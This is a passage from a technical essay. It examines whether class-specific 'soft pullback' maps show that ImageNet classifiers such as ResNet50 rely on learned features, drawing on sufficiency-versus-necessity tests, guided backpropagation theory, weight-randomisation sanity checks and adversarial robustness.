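# Do recognisable, class-specific patterns show that ImageNet classifiers rely on learned features?

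## The claim and what it would take to support it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a score to every class on a fixed list. Many of the best-studied classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tench (a fish), church and ostrich. These classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody specified what they should look for, so researchers have tried to compute pictures that show what drives a given score. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the black box*, altered one step of the usual computation and obtained sharp patterns that resemble the class in question. In the July 2025 abstract, he wrote that this "strongly suggests that neural networks do, in fact, rely on learned interpretable patterns". Whether the patterns support that conclusion depends mostly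 on what "rely" means.

### How a score arises, and why its gradient looks like noise

ResNet50, one of the three networks Satkiewicz used, passes an image through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results to get a sum $z$, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is the same as multiplying $z$ by a hard gate, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. After the last of these layers, each class has its own set of weights, which combine the final outputs into a single number, the class's logit. The network turns the logits into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest probability. The computation from image to logits is called the forward pass.

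The backward pass runs through the same chain in reverse. It starts from one logit and computes, layer by layer, how much that logit would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. The result is the gradient, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) writes as $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $x$ is the image. It has one number for each colour value of each pixel, so people can display it as a picture. An input map is an image-sized array that people display as an explanation of a logit, and the gradient is the simplest example. Once the gates in a ReLU network are fixed, only multiplication and addition remain, so the logit equals the gradient times the image, summed over all pixels, plus a constant. Satkiewicz calls such a map a pullback because it carries the class's weights back to the pixels.

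The gradient for "gazelle" mostly looks like static, a little denser around the animal. One possible explanation is that tiny changes in the input can open or shut the network's gates. For example, suppose a unit computes $z = p - q$ from two pixels with the values $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.49$. The gate is open, and the gradient of the unit's output is +1 for $p$ and −1 for $q$. If $p$ is darkened by 0.02, $z$ becomes −0.01, the gate shuts and both gradient values drop to zero, although the output falls only from 0.01 to 0. ResNet50 has millions of such gates. Smilkov and colleagues showed the effect in a real network by changing a photograph in small steps towards a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel varied widely. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still gives the same explanation.

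Smilkov and colleagues also gave another possible explanation, that the static may be accurate and the pixels scattered seemingly at random really are central to the decision. They noted a separate problem called saturation, where an important feature can have a tiny gradient because the score has already levelled off.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to refute the idea that the noise in gradient maps accurately reflects how the network responds to its input. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10×10 patch of random pixels, and trained a network on these images. Accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient was nonzero on the patch. They concluded that gradient maps can highlight irrelevant features, which ReLU units let through, though they added that not all noise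 need be of this kind. Their argument has a gap, because the experiment shows that the patch carries no information about the label, whereas reliance concerns whether the network responds to the patch. The nonzero gradient correctly indicates that the logit moves, at least slightly, when those pixels change.

Satkiewicz thinks the static hides something orderly. His map, the soft pullback (he called it an "excitation pullback" in 2025), replaces the hard gates with gradual ones in the backward pass only, so the network's predictions do not change. If the static is mostly an accident of the gates, softening them may well uncover what the network uses. But the static may instead accurately reflect what the network does, in which case the softened map shows something the network does not do. A clean map is not enough to tell which is the case.

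### How the argument runs

Satkiewicz conjectures that the pattern of open and shut gates settles early in training around a stable core, so that the trained network approximates a simpler model, linear in a fixed set of features. The soft pullback would then point in roughly the same direction as that simpler model. He treats the pictures as a test of the conjecture. If it is true, soft pullbacks should resemble the target class more than gradients do, and judging by eye, he finds that they clearly do.

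A confirmed prediction of this sort is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether rival explanations predict the same pictures. A reader raised roughly this worry under Satkiewicz's LessWrong post, *it turns out that dnns are remarkably interpretable*, writing that the paper's lead figure "is less strong evidence than one might initially think" because earlier input maps had misled people. Satkiewicz replied that his whole theory was an argument for the maps' faithfulness. He added that the highlighted features are arguably the ones people would pick out, which again appeals to the pictures.

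Later versions are more guarded. A revision from later in 2025 described the contributions as "preliminary and partly speculative". The current version, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2026), no longer mentions reliance in its abstract and instead presents a "faithful" method that recovers "coherent local structures learned by the target neuron". The July 2025 wording is the boldest of the three and would matter most if it were true.

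### Four statements in one sentence

The July sentence, together with the description of the maps just before it, contains at least four statements:

1. People recognise the target class in the pattern.
2. The pattern is class-specific: it changes when one asks about another class on the same photograph.
3. The pattern is learned: training on the labels produced it, and the same architecture with random weights would not yield it.
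4. The network relies on the pattern when it classifies natural images.

Viewers can determine whether a pattern is recognisable. Showing that it is class-specific requires comparing maps for different classes, and showing that it is learned requires a comparison with an untrained network. Showing that the classifier relies on it requires changing the pattern and checking whether the classifier's decision changes. A pattern can meet any of the first three conditions without meeting the next.

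A pattern can be recognisable without being class-specific. For example, an edge detector applied to a photograph of a cat beside a dog produces outlines in which anyone will recognise both animals, but the outlines are the same whichever animal one asks about. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that discards negative values during the backward pass, comes close to doing the same. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, but apparently the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same image.

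Maps can also differ by class without training. Each class has different final weights, so the map for "church" will differ from the map for "tench" even in a network whose weights are all random. Several methods multiply each map by the photograph, which makes the photograph's edges appear in the product. A viewer will then see a recognisable object in two maps that differ by class, even though the network is untrained. This explanation applies only when the object is in the photograph. Satkiewicz also computed maps for absent classes, such as an ostrich. If viewers do see an ostrich in a map made from a photograph of a church, the shape is very unlikely to have come from the church, and training is by far the most likely source. For maps like these, recognisability and class-specificity together are strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the pattern is learned.

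Such patterns are much weaker evidence of reliance. Suppose training has produced an ostrich logit of $10s + 0.1c$, where $s$ measures the shape of the neck and $c$ the pinkness of the skin. In natural photographs, both lie between 0 and 1, and the ostrich logit always leads or trails its nearest competitor by at least 1. Pinkness then contributes at most 0.1 and never changes a decision. Its weight still comes from training, and a picture of pink skin would be recognisable and specific to ostriches. In a synthetic image where $c$ is 100, pinkness adds 10 to the logit. So a method that adds a pattern at unnaturally high strengths can find a large effect for a cue that never changes a decision on natural photographs.

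An unreadable map is also no evidence that a network doesn't rely on learned features, because the network may rely on patterns that no viewer could name.

### Adding a pattern and removing it

Two different experiments could test whether a classifier relies on a pattern. One can add the pattern to an image and see whether the logit rises, which tests sufficiency, or remove it and see whether the logit falls, which tests necessity.

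Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference between showing that activations are sufficient for a behaviour and showing that they are necessary. They study language models by copying internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the model's behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it. They stress that neither result implies the other.

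A simple example is a classifier that scores an image for "ostrich" as $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the evidence from the neck and $b$ is the evidence from the plumage. If each cue contributes 3 when present and 0 when absent, the score is 3 with both cues or either one alone, and 0 with neither. Each cue is sufficient by itself, so removing only one doesn't change the score. The table compares this with two other ways of combining the same cues.

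| Score | Both cues present | Add the neck to an image with neither cue | Remove the neck from an image with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 3 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| min(a, b) | 3 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| a + b | 6 | 0 → 3 | 6 → 3 |

The two tests agree only when the cues are added together. When they are combined by taking the minimum, each cue is necessary but neither is sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the corresponding arrangements inside a network OR, AND and ADDER gates, and reports that search methods that work by removal cannot fully recover the OR gate, which corresponds to taking the maximum.

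The asymmetry also holds for the tiny changes from which input maps are computed. At $a = b = 3$, raising $a$ to 3.1 lifts the score to 3.1, while lowering it to 2.9 leaves the score at 3. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 2.9, the gradient gives all the credit to the neck and none to the plumage, yet deleting the neck would lower the score by only 0.1, because the score would then come from the plumage. An input map that showed only the neck would represent the gradient accurately but would be a poor guide to which features the classifier can do without.

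The tests can also disagree for a second reason, which doesn't require redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers a component whose influence on the output is its activity times a weight. Copying in the component's activity from another input has an effect proportional to the difference between the two activities, while switching the component off has an effect proportional to its activity on the present input. Neither effect bounds the other. For example, an "ostrich neck" component might have weight 1, activity 3 on an ostrich photograph and activity 0 on a church. Copying the ostrich activity into the church run raises the score by 3, but switching the component off in the church run changes nothing because its activity is already 0.

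Experiments that insert a pattern are therefore evidence only of sufficiency. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021), for example, attaching a computed "tench" pattern to other ImageNet images shifted a ResNet-50's attention map towards the pattern. This shows that the network responds to the pattern when it is present, but doesn't establish what the network uses in ordinary photographs of tench.

If removing a feature doesn't change the output, that is weak, though perhaps still useful, evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that compensate when researchers disable the usual ones. The compensation tends to be partial. In one study, the backups made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, which left 0.3 visible. If image classifiers behave similarly, redundancy would shrink the measured effect of a removal without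 hiding it completely. The $\max(3, 3)$ example, where removing one input leaves the output unchanged, is a limiting case.

### What "relies on" should mean

A workable definition is that a network relies on a pattern if changing only that pattern in natural images changes the network's decisions. By this definition, the network in the ostrich example does not rely on pinkness, which is the correct result.

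With the maximum, the classifier relies on the neck in photographs where the plumage is out of frame, because removing the neck lowers the score from 3 to 0. Where both cues are visible, removing the neck alone has no effect, but the classifier still relies on the pair, and a test must remove both to detect this. Since the definition covers more than one natural image, reliance comes in degrees, according to how many natural images a change affects. A fair test therefore removes a pattern both alone and together with its likely substitutes.

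Some researchers assign degrees within a single image instead. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) gives each pixel a "sufficient responsibility" of one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, where an explanation is roughly a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classification without the rest. Suppose this measure is applied to the two cues, with a score of 3 needed to win. Under the maximum, each cue is an explanation by itself and gets a responsibility of 1. Under the minimum, only the pair is an explanation, and each cue gets ½. A removal test would rank the two cases in the opposite order. The measure is useful, but it grades sufficiency, so a high value does not establish that removing the pixel would change the classification. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025)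 divided images into sufficient and necessary parts and found that different models have different patterns of both, so one cannot assume that classifiers are alike in this respect.

The phrase "and nothing else" is the hardest part to satisfy. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes an attempt to measure reliance by suppressing shape, texture or colour in images and recording how much the classifier's performance drops. The result was a pronounced reliance on local shape, which is at least the right kind of evidence for a claim like Satkiewicz's. But the edits meant to remove texture or shape left some of it behind, so a small drop may just mean that the edit was incomplete. A large drop is also ambiguous, because a heavily edited image is unlike anything in the training set and the classifier may perform worse because of the damage itself. A test of the July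 claim would have to compare removing the recognisable pattern with an equally large and equally unnatural edit that leaves the pattern intact.

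## What mathematics says about altered backward passes

Satkiewicz argued that the soft pullback is closer to the network's real decision process than the true gradient. This is surprising because the gradient, by definition, measures how a logit responds to tiny changes in the image. His argument relies on algebra that holds for every ReLU network and on a hypothesis about how training proceeds.

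### The score as a sum over paths

A path starts at one pixel, passes through one unit in each layer and ends at a class's logit. For each path, multiply the pixel's value by every weight and every gate along the way. Adding up the results for all paths gives exactly the logit:

$$f_c(x) = \sum_p \Big(\prod_\ell g_\ell[p_\ell]\Big)\,\omega_{c,p}\,x[p_0]$$

Here $g_\ell[p_\ell]$ is the hard gate of the unit that path $p$ visits in layer $\ell$, $\omega_{c,p}$ is the product of the weights on the path, and $x[p_0]$ is the pixel where the path starts. Each unit's bias counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

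In a small example, an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a network has two hidden units. Unit A computes $x_1 - x_2$ and unit B computes $x_2 - x_1$, each followed by ReLU. The ostrich logit is 3 times A's output plus 2 times B's, and the tench logit is B's output alone. For the image (1, 2), A's sum is −1, so its gate is closed, and B's sum is 1, so its gate is open. The two ostrich paths through A contribute 0, and the two through B contribute −2 and 4, so the ostrich logit is 2. The tench logit is 1, so the network predicts "ostrich".

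In this form the logit is a weighted sum of features (gates times pixels), so Satkiewicz describes networks as linear in "path space". That space is enormous even for a small network: one with 100 inputs and three layers of 100 units has 30,000 connections below its final layer but 100 million paths to each logit. The algebra is correct, but it also holds for a network with random weights, so it is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

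The soft pullback keeps the path weights and replaces each hard gate with $\sigma(z/\tau)$. Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $z$ is the unit's sum in the ordinary forward pass, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how gradual the gate is. Satkiewicz used $\tau = 0.3$ in 2025. In the example, A's gate becomes 0.03 and B's becomes 0.97. Paths through barely active units contribute less, and paths that were blocked only by a single, just-inactive unit now contribute a little.

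He prefers these gates because of how gradients can differ between neighbouring images. When two almost identical images lie on either side of a point where a gate flips, their scores are nearly equal because the score is continuous. The difference between their gradients must therefore be almost perpendicular to the image, but is otherwise unconstrained. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the two gradients to align in the perpendicular directions, because these directions hardly affect that image's score.

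This explains how gradients can be erratic, but the perpendicular directions still matter. Moving along the image itself only scales its contrast. Any other edit, such as replacing a steeple with a long neck, has a perpendicular part, and the gradient in those directions determines how the logit initially responds to that part.

### The path-stability hypothesis

The rest of the argument depends on Satkiewicz's conjecture that the gates settle around a stable core early in training. In a later 2025 version, he states this more exactly and supposes that there is a fixed rule $\pi$ that switches each path on or off for each image. Unlike hard gates, which can switch off only whole units, $\pi$ can switch off single paths. From some early point in training, the scores computed with $\pi$'s switches should correlate strongly with the network's actual scores across the training images. He suggests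 a correlation above 0.9 but says the exact threshold is unimportant. He also assumes that, on each training image, the soft gates' path weights correlate strongly with $\pi$'s ones and zeros.

Satkiewicz describes the resulting simpler model as a kernel machine, which scores an image by how similar its fixed features are to those of the training examples. The real network would be "just a noisy wrapper" around this kernel machine, and the soft pullback would approximate the kernel machine's gradient better than the network's own gradient does.

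| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The logit equals the sum over paths | Proved for every ReLU network |
| With fixed switches, the score is linear in the path weights | Proved |
| Where the switches are constant, the path sum gives the gradient | Proved |
| Fixed switches emerge early and reproduce the scores | Assumed |
| The soft gates approximate those switches | Assumed |
| The soft pullback then points in nearly the same direction as the simpler model's gradient | Needs a further assumption |

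The requirement that the switches settle early is important to the first assumption. If they could settle at the very end, one could choose $\pi$ to be the trained network's own hard gates. The scores would then match perfectly for any network, and the assumption would rule nothing out.

Correlation is also a weak way to compare classifiers. If we add 100 to every image's ostrich score, the new scores have a correlation of 1 with the original ones, but the classifier now labels almost every photograph an ostrich. So a simpler model could satisfy the correlation condition for each class and still make different decisions.

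The last row of the table has a similar gap. Suppose there are 100 paths and $\pi$ switches on 50 of them, each adding 1 to the map at the same pixel. The soft gates switch on the same 50 paths and one more, which adds 1,000 at another pixel. The two lists of switches have a correlation of 0.98, but the maps have a cosine similarity of only 0.05. For the maps to agree, the mismatched paths must also have small weights or cancel each other out. That may be true of trained networks, but the hypothesis doesn't include it.

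Satkiewicz motivates the hypothesis with earlier findings that researchers can prune many weights with little loss of accuracy and that good subnetworks often emerge early in training. These findings are suggestive at best, because a pruned network uses the same remaining weights for every image, whereas $\pi$ selects different paths for different images. In the 2026 version, Satkiewicz and colleagues give a shorter form of the idea in an appendix and leave systematic investigation to future work.

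### Do the soft-gated scores give the same predictions?

The hypothesis is fairly easy to check. If the simpler model mostly determines the network's decisions and the soft gates approximate that model, scores computed with soft gates should usually rank the same class first as the real network does.

The check runs each image through the network twice. The first run is normal and records every unit's sum $z$. The second multiplies each new sum by the gate value $\sigma(z/\tau)$ from the first run, which gives soft-gated scores for all 1,000 classes at once. Repeating this for the validation images shows how often the soft-gated top class agrees with the normal one. The temperature $\tau$ must be the one used for the pictures, because as $\tau$ approaches zero the soft gates become hard gates and agreement becomes perfect by construction.

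High agreement is far from guaranteed, because small differences compound with depth. At $\tau = 0.3$, a unit with a sum of 1 has a gate of 0.966, so a path through fifty such units keeps only 17% of its weight, while a path through fifty units with sums of 2 keeps 94%. Both paths are fully open in the real network.

Satkiewicz concedes that using the soft gates "may however change the network's prediction" if the network was not trained with them. In the September 2025 version, he does not report how often the predictions with and without soft gates agree, even though this check needs no new training and bears directly on his central claim.

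A low rate would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that soft pullbacks capture the decision, while a high rate would support it, though we would learn little about the pictures from it. The soft-gated score is the map multiplied by the image and summed over pixels, so it depends only on the part of the map that points along the image. If a map made from a church photograph contained an ostrich pattern perpendicular to that photograph, deleting the pattern would leave the soft-gated ostrich score unchanged.

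In the two-pixel network, softening the gates further eventually changes which class wins for the image (1, 2). At $\tau = 0.3$, the soft-gated scores are 1.83 for ostrich and 0.97 for tench, so ostrich still wins. Above $\tau \approx 0.91$, tench wins. As $\tau$ goes to infinity, every gate approaches ½, and the maps approach (½, −½) for ostrich and (−½, ½) for tench. These limiting maps are still class-specific, but they no longer depend on the image. For (1, 2), they favour the wrong class, tench, and the ostrich map has the opposite sign to the true gradient, (−2, 2).

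The same limit exists in a deep network, where setting every gate to ½ leaves only the weights, which give one fixed template per class. If training produced the weights, it also produced the template. A map can therefore be learned and class-specific without depending on anything the network computed about the photograph.

Satkiewicz reports that the pictures look similar for temperatures between roughly 0.15 and 0.5, but results in this range do not show what happens in the limit. Computing the fixed templates would be a useful control. If a recognisable ostrich appeared there too, the gates would not be what makes it visible.

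### Guided backpropagation and the recovered image

The best-known mathematical objection to altered backward passes concerns guided backpropagation and a related method, DeconvNet. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that both methods partly reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's decision. The methods differ only in the rule a ReLU unit applies to the signal from the layers above. The table applies the rules to a signal of 2 or −2.

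| Unit's sum | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation | Soft pullback, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.93 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.93 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation throw away negative signals. The gradient and the soft pullback keep them.

Nie and colleagues' first theorem covers a network that applies one layer of small filters to every patch of the image, followed by ReLU and a final layer of class weights. All weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. For each patch, guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that respond positively to it and have positive class weights. These filters point in random directions but all lean towards the patch, so their weighted average points along the patch and everything else cancels. The average does not vanish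 because the class weights that remain are all positive. Placing the averages back where the patches came from yields approximately the original image for every class. This averaging gives each patch the same length, so it also evens out the image's local contrast.

The theorem requires many filters, but Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters of size 3×3×3, on the order of 1,000 are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

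The gradient differs because it keeps the sign of the class weights. These weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the contributions biased towards the patch cancel. A second theorem shows that the gradient of such a network is approximately random noise.

Soft pullbacks also keep the signs, so the image-recovery proof fails for them at the same step. Soft gates give more weight to filters that match the patch, but the class weights that multiply them still average zero, so in this random network the soft pullback should also look mostly like noise. The noise still depends partly on the image, because soft gating makes it slightly stronger along each patch's own direction, with a sign that varies at random from patch to patch.

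Nie and colleagues extended the analysis to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, and to deeper random networks. They noted that the analysis does not apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent Gaussians. For trained networks, they relied mainly on experiments. When they gave a trained VGG-16 network a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed with the chosen class, while the gradient changed greatly.

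*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists altered backward rules as a choice that commonly leads to failed sanity checks and gives guided backpropagation as its example. The warning is reasonable, but the category is too broad to settle whether it applies to soft pullbacks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more favourable account of altered rules in general. It argues that the maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than how much each input matters. If so, a clear picture can be informative, but the strength of a pattern in the map would not measure how much the decision depends on that pattern.

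### Rules that lose information from later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) identified a more general problem, which is that many altered backward rules produce maps that barely depend on the network's later layers. Those layers contain most of what distinguishes one class from another, so such a map cannot explain why the network chose a class.

The backward pass starts from a class's final weights and multiplies them by one matrix per layer. Many altered rules make these matrices non-negative. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. For example, if two perpendicular class vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are repeatedly multiplied by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), their cosine similarity is 0.8 after one multiplication, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. People usually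 rescale a map before displaying it, so the maps for the two classes would look identical.

Soft pullbacks do not meet the non-negativity condition because, although their gates are positive, their weights can still be negative. The product therefore need not collapse. For example, repeated multiplication by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular.

Signed weights do not rule out a collapse either. Repeatedly multiplying the same two class vectors by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) drives them towards opposite directions, so both classes would give the same pattern, with the colours reversed in one. *When Explanations Lie* notes that the convergence problem can arise only when a method modifies the backward pass, and soft pullbacks do modify it. The paper also introduces cosine similarity convergence, which tracks how similar different output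 vectors become as they pass back through the layers. Applying this measurement to soft pullbacks would show how much class information survives at each layer. A complete collapse is already implausible, because different target classes give visibly different patterns on the same photograph.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Even an unaltered gradient can mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a classifier's probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two classes, the probability of the first is

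$$P_1(x) = \frac{e^{f_1(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f_1(x) - f_2(x))}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to both logits leaves their difference, and therefore every probability and decision, unchanged. But it adds the gradient of $g$ to both gradient maps. If that gradient were a large picture of a cat, the cat would dominate the map of every class, although it has no influence on what the network predicts.

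In the two-pixel network, the gradients at (1, 2) are (−2, 2) for ostrich and (−1, 1) for tench. Adding $g(x) = 10x_1$ to both logits changes them to (8, 2) and (9, 1). Judging by either map, the first pixel now matters most and favours that map's class. The ostrich gradient minus the tench gradient is still (−1, 1), so subtracting one class's gradient from another's removes the effect of $g$.

The same subtraction works for soft pullbacks. Once the forward pass has fixed the soft gates, the backward pass is linear in the signal that enters at the top, so anything that contributes equally to both logits contributes equally to both maps and cancels. Satkiewicz also makes pictures with a procedure called PullbackAscent, which moves an image several steps along its soft pullback and displays the total change. The cancellation isn't exact for these pictures, because the ascents towards two classes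 pass through different images. To make it exact, one would have to use the difference between the two soft pullbacks at every step.

This argument is only a partial objection to Satkiewicz's pictures. A shared function can explain features that appear for every target, such as the outlines of the photographed object, but it cannot explain why an ostrich appears when the target is "ostrich" and not when it is "golf ball". The difference map is therefore more useful for understanding why the network preferred one class to another.

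### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

Networks that have had adversarial training produce recognisable patterns without any change to the backward pass. In this training, each image is first altered, within a small limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of such networks line up with features that people can see. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found similar gradients in classifiers made robust by adding random noise, which suggests that robustness itself matters more than the training method.

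Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this with robustness to "off-manifold" changes, which take an image away from the set of natural images. Suppose a network's margin for the correct class is 4, and the margin's gradient has a component of 3 in directions in which natural images vary and 4 in directions in which they don't. The gradient's total length is then 5, so an attacker who may move the image by 0.5 can reduce the margin by about 2.5, to 1.5. Without the off-manifold component, the gradient's length would be 3 and the same attack would reduce the margin only to about 2.5. Robust training therefore removes sensitivity to changes that don't occur among natural images, and the remaining gradient is more likely to look like part of a natural image.

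Satkiewicz suggests that adversarial training may supply the incentive that ordinary training lacks to align gradients in directions perpendicular to the image. In a robust network, training has removed most of the unwanted sensitivity, so the clean gradient correctly describes the network. A standard network still has that sensitivity, and softening the gates at most removes it from the resulting picture.

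Omitting some of a classifier's sensitivity from a map may be acceptable for a claim about reliance. If natural images never vary in some direction, sensitivity in that direction cannot affect decisions on those images, and a map that omits it is arguably better for this purpose. But nothing guarantees that soft gates remove only this kind of sensitivity.

Take a version of Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical model with numbers chosen for illustration. One clearly visible feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 faint features each lean towards the correct label by 0.03, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each faint feature is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time, so a standard classifier will depend mostly on them. An attacker can reverse the faint features by shifting each by 0.06, so a robust classifier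 has to rely on the visible one.

The faint features vary with the class in natural data, so the standard classifier relies on them by any sensible definition. A map that showed only the visible feature would look much better than this classifier's gradient but leave out most of what drives its decisions. Experiments would have to test whether soft pullbacks do this to real ImageNet networks, because the maps could be recognisable either way.

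### Same function, different map

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some popular explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves when its input changes. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, when applied to sufficiently flexible models. A method is complete if its values for an input add up to the difference between the model's score for that input and a baseline score. It is linear if its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each.

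A model with a single input shows the basic problem. If its score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, completeness requires the method to assign the input a value of 1, whether the score is rising or falling at that point.

Soft pullbacks are not complete, so these theorems do not apply to them. Multiplying the map by the image and adding up the pixels gives the soft-gated score, which can differ from the logit. In the two-pixel example, the soft-gated score for ostrich was 1.83 and the logit was 2. The plain gradient is not complete in general either.

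Soft pullbacks have a different limitation. By definition, they depend on how a unit's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the network's output. If one multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output and gradient stay the same for every image. But the unit's sum is now ten times larger, so its soft gate changes from $\sigma(z/\tau)$ to $\sigma(10z/\tau)$, and the map changes with it. Batch normalisation, a standard component that puts the units' sums on comparable scales, reduces this problem in practice, and Satkiewicz says it is why a single shared gate function works well. It doesn't remove the dependence, because each unit also has a learned scale that one can alter in the same way.

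One can exploit this to insert an arbitrary picture. Let $z$ be a sum whose weights form the picture $w$, and add the following term to the ostrich logit:

$$A\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)\Big]$$

The two parts always cancel, so the term is zero for every image. The true gradient of the term is therefore zero everywhere too. The soft pullback, however, gains

$$A\,w\,\big[\sigma(z/\tau) - \sigma(2z/\tau)\big]$$

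With $\tau = 0.3$ and $z = 0.3$, the bracket is about −0.15. Setting $A = -1000$ therefore adds 150 times the picture to the ostrich map without changing the network's output on any image. Subtracting another class's map would not remove the picture, because it appears only in the ostrich map.

The agreement check would probably catch this example, because the soft-gated ostrich score rises by about 45, enough to change many predictions. Ordinary training is also very unlikely to produce cancelling pairs on this scale. But the construction rules out any general proof that soft pullbacks show what a ReLU network relies on, because two networks that behave identically on every image can have completely different maps. If the patterns reflect reliance in ResNet50, they do so because of the particular way training arranged its weights, and only experiments on trained networks can establish that.

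## Do the patterns vanish when the weights are random?

The simplest experiment on a trained network is to replace its weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map still shows a recognisable ostrich, training did not produce it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this weight-randomisation test because they found visual inspection misleading. They showed that some widely used input maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data.

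### How the test works

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They used the trained network to compute a map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They then gave the final layer random weights and computed the map again. Next they randomised the block below as well, and continued downwards in 17 stages until no trained weights remained. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each map depends on.

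At every stage, they measured how similar the new map was to the original. They calculated rank correlation, which orders the pixels by value and compares the two orders, for both the signed and absolute values. The absolute values ignore whether a pixel raises or lowers the logit. They also used a structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of light and dark, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

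Ignoring the signs can change the conclusion. Suppose a map gives four pixels the values 4, −3, 2 and −1, and after randomisation the values are 4, 3, −2 and −1. The absolute values have a rank correlation of 1, and a picture of them would look the same before and after, but the rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2.

The plain gradient changed substantially in the test, as did Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation did not change, no matter how many layers had random weights, which fits Nie and colleagues' proof that the method partly reconstructs the input. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, did not change either.

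Results were mixed for two other methods, one that multiplies the gradient by the photograph and Integrated Gradients, which first averages the gradient along a path from a blank image. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird was still visible after many more blocks had been randomised. Someone looking at the pictures would have missed the change.

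Adebayo and colleagues also ran a label-randomisation test. They trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, then compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A network trained on shuffled labels has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. The gradient maps again changed, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. These experiments used small networks and small images of digits and clothing, so they provide little direct evidence about ImageNet classifiers.

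The label test is stricter than the weight test. A network trained on shuffled labels has still seen the photographs, and it may have learned to tell them apart using units that respond to feathers or wheels. If its maps also contained feathers, they would come from training but not from the meaning of the labels. An ostrich that appears only when the target is "ostrich" should vanish in both tests, because the images labelled "ostrich" after shuffling have nothing in common.

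### Sharp pictures without learning

Multiplying a map by the photograph is the easiest way to get a sharp picture from an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product, especially when most of the image's pixels were zero.

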